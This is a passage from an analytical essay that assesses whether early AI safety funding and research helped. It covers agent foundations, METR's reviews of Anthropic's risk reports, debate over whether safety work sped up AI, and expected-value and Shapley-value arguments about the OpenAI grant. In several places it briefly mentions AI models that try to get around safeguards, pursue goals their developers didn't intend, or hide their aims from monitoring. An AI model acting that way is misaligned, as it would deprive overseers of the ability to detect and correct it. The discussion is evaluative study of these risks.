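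Ngo, who now works in the field, disagrees about its prospects. He hopes a theory of intelligence could make neural networks safe even though people built them without one. He says a logic professor told him that the result on probability and truth from MIRI's 2012 workshop belongs in every logic textbook. That is good evidence of the result's mathematical quality, but it doesn't show that the result made AI safer.

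Some of Ngo's readers also objected that a deep theory of intelligence would help people build more capable machines as well as safer ones. MIRI shared this worry, and for some years kept its new research private by default. This makes its output hard to judge, because outsiders can't count any important results it withheld. Unlike RLHF, the public research on agent foundations is work that few others would have done, and it has so far changed little outside mathematics.

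### Testing by outsiders

Early recruits started the independent testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, though it developed just after the early period. Christiano left OpenAI at the beginning of 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Barnes built a testing team there in 2022, which later became METR, a separate non-profit. Here too, the connection to the early period is more through people than through any large early grant.

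In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR also issued an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the report. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes a more ambitious project, an assessment of the risk from a whole company. METR thinks repeating such an assessment periodically is much more promising than examining each model when it is released, because a misaligned model could do damage inside a company before then.

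Companies test their own models, and would have done so without any philanthropy, because a chatbot that helped someone build a weapon would be ruinous for them. Governments also set up testing institutes after ChatGPT was released. But a company has much less reason to pay for a public assessment that it doesn't control, and some of the governments' experts came from the AI safety community. Irving, for example, left industry for Britain's institute.

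METR doesn't fully control its verdicts either. For a review in October 2026, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, though it removed nothing. In response to Anthropic's comments, METR changed minor wording, clarified some points and improved part of its methodology. For a review the following month, METR had much wider access to private data, and Anthropic could remove only non-public information. METR could also tell readers whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed.

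Independent testing was the least likely of the four results to come from commercial incentives. The benefit so far is better knowledge of the risk, which reduces the danger only if companies or governments act on it.

### Matthews changes his mind

Matthews retracted his 2015 judgment in April 2026. He blamed his assumption that computer scientists, banks and insurers would have reacted if the danger were serious, and his distrust of anything that sounded like futurism. The early AI people forecast better than those institutions. In 2024 one of them predicted $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, which sounded wild then, and Matthews now expects $650 billion to $700 billion.

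Matthews also thinks that the people he met were able to do very important work because they took AI seriously so early. Besides Olah, he names Amanda Askell, who is responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the research group Redwood. Matthews discloses that he works for Coefficient Giving, whose grants look better if he is right. That is a reason to examine his claims about impact more closely, but it doesn't count against his account of the forecasts, which anyone can check.

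One long-time sceptic accepted that the safety community had been right about AI's progress, and had even been too cautious in its predictions, but denied that this showed it had made AI any safer. The sceptic argued that films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous machines familiar decades earlier, and that any company selling AI would want it to be reliable. They couldn't name a breakthrough by MIRI in 25 years or by Redwood in five, and suspected that the movement would have done more good if it had stuck to malaria nets and hen welfare.

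A defender replied that Redwood had pioneered AI control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. The defender also listed testing groups, government institutes and training programmes that owed something to effective altruism. Another reader pointed out that these are all intermediate steps, because an institute reduces risk only if its work does. The defender agreed, and said that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

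That is a fair answer, but it means that Matthews's reversal is only weak evidence that the early researchers improved the outcome, though it is evidence that they chose an important subject.

### Whether safety researchers sped up AI

Ngo makes a harsher charge, that safety researchers helped build the technology they feared. If he is right, early safety work did harm, in addition to using money that could have done good elsewhere. People working on the problems of fraud or surveillance would have had to deal sooner with the misuse of more powerful tools, whether or not they ever lost a grant.

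henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* draws part of its evidence from the growth of language models at OpenAI. Amodei pushed for larger models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed one that could hold a real conversation about human values. For GPT-3, he wanted all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer. henryaj quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account, in which many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that the idea would work.

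In 2020, Amodei and others at OpenAI also published "scaling laws" describing how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. With enough data and computing power, a model ten times larger had an error about 16% lower. henryaj argues that without this regularity nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model.

Senior researchers at DeepMind believed that an AI needed to learn from an environment, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Irving's arrival was the deciding factor in DeepMind's turn to language models. He warned his new colleagues that they were already in a race, and in 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model.

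Safety advocates also contributed to the companies' origins. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel at an event Thiel hosted with MIRI. Thiel told Mallaby that the endorsement meant a lot to him, although Mallaby thinks one of Thiel's partners was mainly responsible for the first investment. Sam Altman proposed OpenAI to Elon Musk by arguing that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so somebody other than Google should develop it first. Some of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff later left to found Anthropic, which became OpenAI's closest rival.

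Estimates of the total effect differ enormously, and Christiano's estimate of a few days covered only his own part. One defender of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which bought a board seat, guessed that people with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI. But the defender also thought that the money had made almost no difference and that most of these people would have worked there without the grant. If so, donors should get little of the blame, because people's decisions to work at OpenAI mattered far more than the funding.

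Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that even a small early advance can have large effects, because progress builds on itself. But if AI's capability doubles every year, a one-off improvement of 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days, even though the gap in capability keeps widening. An early advance changes those dates by much more only if it also makes progress faster from then on, for example by attracting investors. ChatGPT did attract investors, so Conjecture's argument is much stronger for its launch than for a typical research paper.

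Christiano also makes the overhang argument in defence. If researchers hold back an obvious improvement, unused chips and neglected techniques accumulate, and someone later exploits them all at once. Steady progress gives the world more warning, and he thinks most useful safety research has to wait for systems that are close to dangerous anyway. He would rather see powerful AI arrive when training it costs $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending could not then jump as suddenly.

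Ngo replies that this reasoning has no stopping point. Each person who speeds up one ingredient of AI assumes that another will limit progress, and safety-minded people have found reasons to speed up nearly all of them, including algorithms, investment, and even visas for researchers. AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so funding was evidently not a fixed limit. His reply is persuasive against using the overhang argument as a general justification for speeding up AI, but it doesn't show that any particular delay would have been useful.

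Ngo is confident that people who set out to slow a danger and ended up speeding it up should not be trusted with great power, though he says he isn't sure that faster AI has been bad for the world. His judgment is about character and institutions, so it could be right even if AI turns out well.

### Blame and credit shrink together

The standard reply to Ngo is that commercial incentives would soon have produced the same technology. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, in 2017 without any help from safety donors. Computing power was getting cheaper every year, and the first company to offer a good chatbot stood to make a lot of money. Ngo himself rejects Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have created large language models, and henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway.

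Ngo answers that in practice the "someone else" was usually another safety researcher making the same excuse. If either of two colleagues would have finished a project, each can truthfully say it would have happened without them, yet it might not have happened if neither had been there. The reply therefore works well for one researcher but less well for the whole community. Dividing responsibility in such cases requires formal methods of sharing credit.

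The argument that AI would have developed similarly anyway reduces the credit for benefits as well as the blame for harms. If a rival company would have released an assistant trained with RLHF a year later, early safety researchers are responsible for only one year of faster AI development and one year of assistants that follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests. A defender of their work can't dismiss the harm as inevitable and then claim the full benefit. Likewise, a sceptic who thinks AI would have developed much the same way without the safety community can't also adopt Ngo's charge that the community started a race.

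Early safety researchers deserve less credit or blame for work that companies would have done anyway. Companies had strong reasons to develop RLHF and larger models, weaker reasons to study deception inside a network, and very little reason to have outsiders publicly evaluate their models. If commercial incentives would soon have produced the work that accelerated AI development, the early community's lasting contribution is mostly in interpretability and testing, and its record looks better than Ngo suggests. If not, the community bears much more responsibility for that acceleration.

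Case studies also leave out decisions not to publish, so they undercount the safety community's caution and would miss any harm that secrecy caused. In a comment on Ngo's essay, a researcher recalled that early in 2023 his group saw that language models would do better with space to write out their thoughts. The group published nothing about this, to avoid speeding up AI. He said it got almost no credit and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

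Anthropic is the hardest result of early safety work to assess. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi describes an exchange in which Amodei listed costly steps the company had taken, such as strict filters on biological information and the delayed release of a powerful model. His critic, Nathan Calvin, pointed to $500 billion in computing deals and the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down. Zvi thinks a company can be the best one available and still fall short. Whether Anthropic's existence counts for or against early safety work depends on what nobody knows, which is what company would have taken its place.

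### Why the risk was still low in 2026

METR's review of October 2026 is the closest thing to an outside judgment on what this work has achieved. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its alignment training, the part of training meant to give a model acceptable goals.

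They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Early safety research therefore deserves little credit for the absence of a catastrophe so far. Anthropic had many safety researchers and the tools that early recruits helped invent, yet it could not show that its models were safe because of those tools. This finding is limited because the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, called their own work fairly lightweight, and looked at one company and one kind of danger. They also did not find that alignment training has no effect. RLHF could prevent many everyday failures without protecting against a model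 that hid its aims.

The early researchers would also object that they were preparing for more capable machines than those of July 2026. Machines that would test that preparation may arrive soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If risk has been low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, safeguards will soon have to do more to keep it low.

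## How to weigh the choice in retrospect

Anyone judging an early safety grant today can ask whether it was a sound decision given what people knew at the time (the ex ante verdict) or whether it turned out well (the ex post verdict). The two can differ, as when a drunk driver makes a bad decision but gets home safely. A good decision can also turn out badly. Suppose a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can expect to live ten more years. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise that to fifteen years if he survives it, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Allowing for that risk, he can expect 13.8 more years with the operation, so he should have it, and the decision would still have been right if he died during surgery.

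Many people don't judge decisions this way. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 people the heart patient's story. Those who heard that the operation had failed rated the same decision about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations lower than those who heard that it had succeeded. Even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations.

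Outcomes are an even poorer guide to safety grants. Suppose a grant lowered the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9999%. Humanity would very probably have survived either way, so its survival is almost no evidence about the grant. A retrospective judgment therefore has to be a better estimate of the same probabilities, made with later information. Outcomes are more useful for judging a donor who has made many forecasts. Open Philanthropy's staff, for example, gave Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre a 50% chance of reaching a certain size and reputation within two years. Checking a hundred such forecasts could show far more about the staff's judgment than checking one.

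### Hindsight

People who know how something ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Some students also read that one of the endings had happened, though often it hadn't. On average they thought that ending had been 10.8 percentage points more likely than students who read only the account did. When Fischhoff told another 80 students an ending but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, the gap shrank only to 9.2 points.

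Later evidence mostly supports hindsight bias, though the size of the effect varies. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One succeeded, with an effect of 0.60 among 890 participants, and two failed. One of the failed attempts, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found an effect of only 0.12 among 431 Brazilians. The two failures may not be independent, because both also looked at depressive symptoms and report the main result in almost the same words.

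Asking people explicitly for a foresight judgment may help more than Fischhoff's results suggest. In a 2022 experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged an outcome with hindsight gave it an average probability of about 59%. When the researchers then asked them for a foresight judgment, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual hindsight bias.

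Hindsight can distort the verdict on early safety work in either direction. People who think first of how fast AI has advanced will probably feel that donors in 2016 should have seen it coming, while those who think first of OpenAI's race with its rivals will feel that Open Philanthropy should have foreseen that race. Documents from the time partly guard against this. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 forecast and the write-up of the OpenAI grant show that Open Philanthropy took seriously the possibility that advanced AI would arrive early, and knew that OpenAI was mostly advancing AI. But the write-up left out some of the reasoning, so part of the case as it stood at the time can't be checked.

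### What $30 million had to achieve

The OpenAI grant is a useful example because it was large and its critics think it did harm. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for about $5,000 to $5,500. At $5,000 per life, the $30 million would have saved 6,000 lives if it had all gone to those charities. If a fifth of it would otherwise have gone to them, the lost donations would have saved 1,200 lives. A fifth is the top of the range implied by Open Philanthropy's budget rules.

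To make up for this loss, the grant had to save at least as many lives in expectation by making extinction less likely:

**break-even cut in risk = lives lost elsewhere ÷ lives at stake**

If we count only the 8 billion people alive, the grant breaks even if it cut the chance of extinction by 7.5 in 10 million, or by 1.5 in 10 million at the lower displacement share. If AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction, the grant had to cut that risk by about one part in 13,000, or one part in 67,000 at the lower share.

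The $5,000 price is for more recent donations. A donor in early 2017 would have used a lower one, which makes the grant harder to justify. Plant (2016) quoted GiveWell's estimate of $3,500 per child's life in *Are You Sure You Want To Donate To The Against Malaria Foundation?*, but warned readers not to take it too seriously. In 2017, GiveWell's median estimate was that the Against Malaria Foundation needed $2,455 to do as much good as preventing one young child's death. Ten contributors each entered their own judgments, and their results ranged from $555 to $6,321. The lowest result was from Karnofsky, who took the board seat that came with the OpenAI grant.

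| Price of a life | Lives $30 million would save | Break-even at a share of 1 (per 10 million) | Break-even at a share of 0.2 (per 10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (recent) | 6,000 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| $3,500 (December 2016) | 8,600 | 10.7 | 2.1 |
| $2,455 (2017 median) | 12,200 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| $555 (Karnofsky, 2017) | 54,100 | 67.6 | 13.5 |

The estimated cost of saving a life was also still changing in 2017. At the end of that year, GiveWell (2017) raised its estimate of the Against Malaria Foundation's cost-effectiveness from 4 to 6 times that of cash transfers. If its estimate for cash stayed the same, the estimated cost per life fell by a third.

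GiveWell's *Our top charities for giving season 2017* (2017) reported that several health charities could absorb tens of millions of dollars more, so these prices should roughly hold for a sum as large as $30 million. The same post announced that Good Ventures would raise its yearly support for these charities from $50 million to $75 million, an increase two and a half times the size of OpenAI's yearly instalment.

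With a share of 0.2, $24 million would have gone somewhere else. If that money would have paid for pandemic prevention or later safety grants, it might also have cut the risk of extinction, and the OpenAI grant had to do more good than those alternatives too. Passing the test at 1.5 in 10 million shows only that the grant did more good than the health charities would have done with the money.

Whether the grant passes the tests in the table depends on guesses about three probabilities. Suppose OpenAI had a 5% chance of building the first transformative AI, such a system had a 1% chance of causing extinction, and a friendly director had a 1% chance of preventing that. The reduction in extinction risk is then 50 in 10 million, and the grant passes every test except the strictest. If each guess was three times too high, the reduction is 1.9 in 10 million, and the grant passes only the easiest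 test. It was impossible in 2017 to rule out either set of guesses, and it still is.

### If the grant also raised the risk

So far, the calculation has left out the chance that the grant did harm. Suppose it had a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 20 in 10 million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, for instance by helping a company that went on to speed up AI. The expected reduction in risk is then 4 in 10 million. At the 2017 median price, the grant still passes if health charities would have received a fifth of the money, but it fails if they would have received all of it.

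If the grant has a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction in risk falls to 2 in 10 million, which fails both tests. If the odds are reversed, the grant raises the risk by an expected 2 in 10 million, an expected loss of 1,600 lives on top of whatever the health charities lost.

A small change in the odds that a grant did harm matters about as much as the whole argument over whether it displaced other priorities. Critics who think safety money helped start a race to build AI have a potentially stronger case against the OpenAI grant than critics who think that money was taken from malaria programs. This is less true of grants that could hardly have sped up AI, such as those for mathematics with no use in building it.

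### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have come later. If those lives count, a smaller reduction in extinction risk would have been enough to justify the grant. With Nick Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future lives, the reduction needed is so small that almost any chance of helping would justify the grant, and almost any chance of harm would make it a mistake.

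Some philosophers deny that failing to create a happy person is a loss, because nobody exists to miss out. For them, the break-even point doesn't change. Others reply that this reasoning would also excuse policies that most people think are wrong. A policy that ruins the planet, for example, also changes which people meet and have children, so the people born afterwards would not otherwise have existed and couldn't complain that it made them worse off.

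Counting future people doesn't have to produce astronomical numbers. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argued that believing extinction risk is high tends to weaken the case for reducing it. In the simplest version of his model, every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and removing all of this century's risk makes it worth five. At a risk of 2%, the same change raises the value from 49 centuries to 50. The gain is one century's value in both cases because later centuries remain as dangerous as before.

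The gain from a fixed cut in risk is the cut multiplied by *v*/*r*, so it shrinks as the risk rises. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has put the risk over the coming century at one in six. If it stayed there for ever, which he doesn't expect, getting safely through this century would be worth six centuries, this one and an expected five more. At today's birth rate that is about 80 billion lives, and the $30 million grant would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.75 in 10 million, a tenth of the original figure. Thorstad's argument is therefore a strong reply to anyone who relies on 10^52 lives, but it doesn't refute the ordinary case for a grant.

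The main reply to Thorstad is that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk later. If the risk fell to one in a thousand per century after this one, the future would be worth about a thousand centuries, and surviving the present century would matter far more. Proponents hope that settlements on other planets or well-behaved AI will lower the risk. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false because the risk would have to stay very low for a very long time. For a donor who gives it only a 10% chance, the expected value of the future is still about a hundred centuries. But the donor is then relying on an unlikely hypothesis under which the future is enormously valuable, and critics distrust that kind of reasoning.

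### Very small probabilities

Even the modest break-even figures are tiny, and some people think nobody should act on chances below one in a million. A bed net also has only a small chance of saving a life, roughly one in a thousand for a net that costs about $5. But a charity that hands out a million nets can be almost certain of saving hundreds of people, because the successes and failures average out. A thousand safety grants don't average out this way because they all affect a single event, so all of them could turn out to have made no difference.

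A fixed cut-off gives different answers depending on how the work is divided. Under a cut-off of one in a million, a grant that cuts the risk by 0.75 in a million is worthless, while a programme of ten such grants is worth a great deal. Someone who applied the rule to each grant separately would never fund the programme. The rule works better for whole programmes, but donors then have to agree on which grants belong to one.

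A better reason for distrust is that the small numbers rest on almost no evidence. Dylan Matthews made this objection in 2015, and the replies he received apply better to the field as a whole than to a single grant. People can reasonably disagree about whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 10%, but nobody has data on whether a board seat cuts that risk by 50 or 0.05 in 10 million. It is therefore sensible to require that a grant's expected benefits exceed its cost by a wide margin. A grant that breaks even only on its supporters' preferred estimates is a poor bet, even if each estimate seems reasonable.

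### The value of one researcher

In 2026 a first-year university student, who was choosing between safety research and starting a company to give away the profits, tried to put a price on a safety career. The student's main assumptions were:

- AI has a 0.75% chance of causing a catastrophe.
- Each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes 5% of that risk.
- A new graduate contributes 1.7 researcher-years before advanced AI arrives, out of a total of about 15,000.
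- Only 30% of that contribution would not have happened anyway.
- About 90 billion people are at stake, including future generations.

The student concluded that the career would do as much good as giving $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities at their present effectiveness. Matching it with yearly donations until advanced AI arrives would take about $5.1 million a year for about three and a half years. That total is higher because the student expected donations to achieve less as advanced AI became more likely. At $4,000 per life saved, however, the listed inputs multiply out to only about half of the $13.6 million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today would also reduce the yearly donation from $5.1 million to about $450,000, which a successful founder could afford.

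On these assumptions, one career cuts the risk by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in 10 million. The OpenAI grant had to cut it by 7.5 in 10 million to break even, which is equivalent to 20 to 40 such careers, or four to eight at the lower displacement share. But under the doubling rule, if people had done only 300 researcher-years of safety work by 2017, the same contribution would have counted about fifty times as much then, and a single good recruit could have justified the grant.

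That result depends entirely on the 5%, and nobody has measured it. Readers also pointed out that the student's model omitted the chance of doing harm. One cost-effectiveness calculator that does include harm assumes that a small safety project has a 96.4% chance of changing nothing and that, if it does have an effect, the effect has a 30% chance of being bad. Another reader wanted a comparison with other work on long-term risks, since someone who cares about future generations is unlikely to see a malaria charity as the main alternative.

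### Who gets the credit

All these calculations attribute the whole reduction in risk to one grant or one person, but usually several people are needed. Suppose a project succeeds if a team does the research and at least one of two willing funders pays. If either funder had stayed out, the other would have paid, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0. The team has an impact of 1 because the project would fail without it, but the project would also fail if both funders stayed out.

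The Shapley value, devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way to divide credit among the participants in a project. It is calculated as if they joined one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the participant whose arrival completes the project gets all the credit, and each participant's share is their average credit over all the orders. A team T and two funders, A and B, can join in six orders.

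| Order of joining | Who completes the project |
|---|---|
| T, A, B | A |
| T, B, A | B |
| A, T, B | T |
| A, B, T | T |
| B, T, A | T |
| B, A, T | T |

The team completes the project in four of the six orders and each funder in one, so the team's share is 2/3 and each funder's is 1/6. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gets the same shares for an organisation that can hire either of two equally good applicants. Each funder's share falls as the number of funders grows. With ten funders, the team gets 10/11 and each funder gets 1/110.

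Shapley's method is the only one that combines several attractive properties, including that the shares always add up to the total, participants who contribute equally get equal shares, and someone who never makes a difference gets nothing. Counterfactual impacts can add up to more or less than the total. For example, Newton and Leibniz each have a counterfactual impact of 0 on the invention of calculus, because the other would have invented it anyway, while the Shapley value gives each of them half.

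The method divides blame as well as credit. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say the damage would have happened without them, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of it. Safety researchers are in a similar position if they helped speed up AI and say a colleague would have done the same.

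Sempere also wants donors to use Shapley values when they decide what to fund. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they share the large project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, so both prefer it, although the two small projects would do 20 units of good in total. If they use Shapley values instead, each is credited with 7.5 for the large project and 10 for a small one, so they choose the small projects.

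The advice fails if Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the large project. Alice can then add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding a small one, so she should complete it, but crude use of Shapley values would lead her to fund the small one instead. Using Shapley values this way can also waste money. If one donor is almost certain to pay for a project that saves three lives, a second donor could claim half the credit, 1.5 lives, by paying for it too. Funding a neglected project that saves one life would earn the second donor less credit but save one more person.

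Defenders answer that Alice should treat Bob's payment as fixed and apply Shapley values only to choices that are still open. That gives the right answer, but when everyone else's choices are fixed, a lone donor's Shapley value is the same as their counterfactual impact. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues for using Shapley values when funders share goals and can cooperate. Large funders respond to each other year after year, so if one always waits for others to pay, the others may start waiting too.

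Shapley values also have the practical weakness of depending on how one counts the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity reminds Indian parents to vaccinate their children. Its share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies. OpenAI's early backers could count as one group or as a dozen people, and nobody knows what any smaller combination of them would have achieved.

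For a donor deciding whether to give, the better question is what the money would change. GiveWell began to estimate this more formally in 2017 by assigning probabilities to three outcomes if the charity didn't pay: a government would fund the whole programme, it would keep paying the same amount as before, or the programme would go unfunded. Its $2,455 estimate for malaria nets already allowed for other funders' reactions; without that allowance, it would have been $1,915. A fair comparison has to make the same allowance for safety grants. If another donor would have given OpenAI the $30 million, Open Philanthropy's grant bought little besides the board seat. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for dividing praise and blame among people who made their choices together.

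### Years gained

When others would have made the same discovery later, early work earns credit only for the years in between. In this speed-up model:

**credit = years gained × value of having the result for a year**

Suppose that in 2021 early researchers found a way to detect deceptive AI systems, and companies would otherwise have found it in 2025. Suppose also that once dangerous systems exist, the method cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in a million a year. If dangerous systems had appeared at the start of 2023, the early researchers would deserve credit for two years of lower risk, or 2 in a million. If such systems appear only in 2030, the researchers deserve no credit, because companies would have had the method by then.

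METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models in July 2026 mainly to their limited capabilities. If the same is true of other companies' models, early work on any technique that others would have found by then has so far done almost nothing to prevent extinction, however widely the technique is used. It may have made everyday products safer. The most important work for preventing extinction is work that would otherwise still be missing when dangerous systems arrive.

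Under the model, building a field earns more credit than making a single discovery. If Russell's centre brought the whole field forward by a year, every later result also comes a year sooner, including any that will arrive only just in time. By the same reasoning, someone who brought dangerous AI forward by a year took a year of preparation away from everyone else.

### Spending early or waiting

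In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published in 2014 before Open Philanthropy had made any safety grants, Toby Ord asked when people should work on existential risks. The main reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that another danger mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done early could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

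Ord thought other kinds of work were worth more if people did them early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should change course soon. Training and political influence are more useful the longer people have them. Growth builds on itself, and an early hour spent on recruitment could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages that each depend on the one before, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He also thought some research was worth doing early because it can show whether a danger is real, earn academic respect and keep a movement together.

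By this standard, Open Philanthropy's grants were better timed than MIRI's research. The Berkeley centre was meant to bring people into the field, and the OpenAI grant was meant to let Open Philanthropy respond to whatever happened. Agent foundations was a bet on specific research, the kind of work that nearsightedness hurts most. MIRI's supporters could answer that deep theory takes many stages, so it has to start early. One commenter on the essay also argued that doing research is a better way to attract people who want to do it than talking about it, which attracts people who like to talk.

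Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050. AI has since advanced faster than many people expected, which makes waiting look worse now. But Ord could already have given more weight to the chance of an early arrival, because early work matters most in that case, when there would be no time to make up for its absence. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people working on the problem should plan their efforts jointly with that uncertainty in mind.

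Donors could also have invested their money until the problem was clearer. At 7% a year, $30 million in 2017 would have grown to about $55 million by 2026. For health charities, waiting would have gained nothing, since the larger sum would save about 11,000 lives at $5,000 each, while the original could have saved about 12,200 at the 2017 median cost. GiveWell has changed its methods since 2017, so the two costs aren't strictly comparable.

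For safety research the answer is less clear. If later research is worth ten times as much, waiting and investing the money in the meantime multiplies what a dollar achieves by about 18. But the number of technical safety researchers grew about twentyfold, from roughly 30 in 2017 to 600 in 2025. If each doubling of the field's work does the same amount of good, one more researcher now adds only about a twentieth as much as in 2017. The two effects roughly cancel, and neither number is precise enough to show which is larger.

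People who favoured waiting also argued on practical grounds that the safety groups donors trusted already had enough money, and that untested groups might do more harm than good. Their opponents answered that the danger was growing faster than any investment. One of them estimated that private spending on AI research had grown 27% a year since 2015, nearly four times the 7% that a donor who waited might have earned by investing.

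Some opportunities also disappear. In 2017 a charity could get a seat on OpenAI's board when it gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. It is hard to imagine OpenAI offering a seat for $55 million in 2026.
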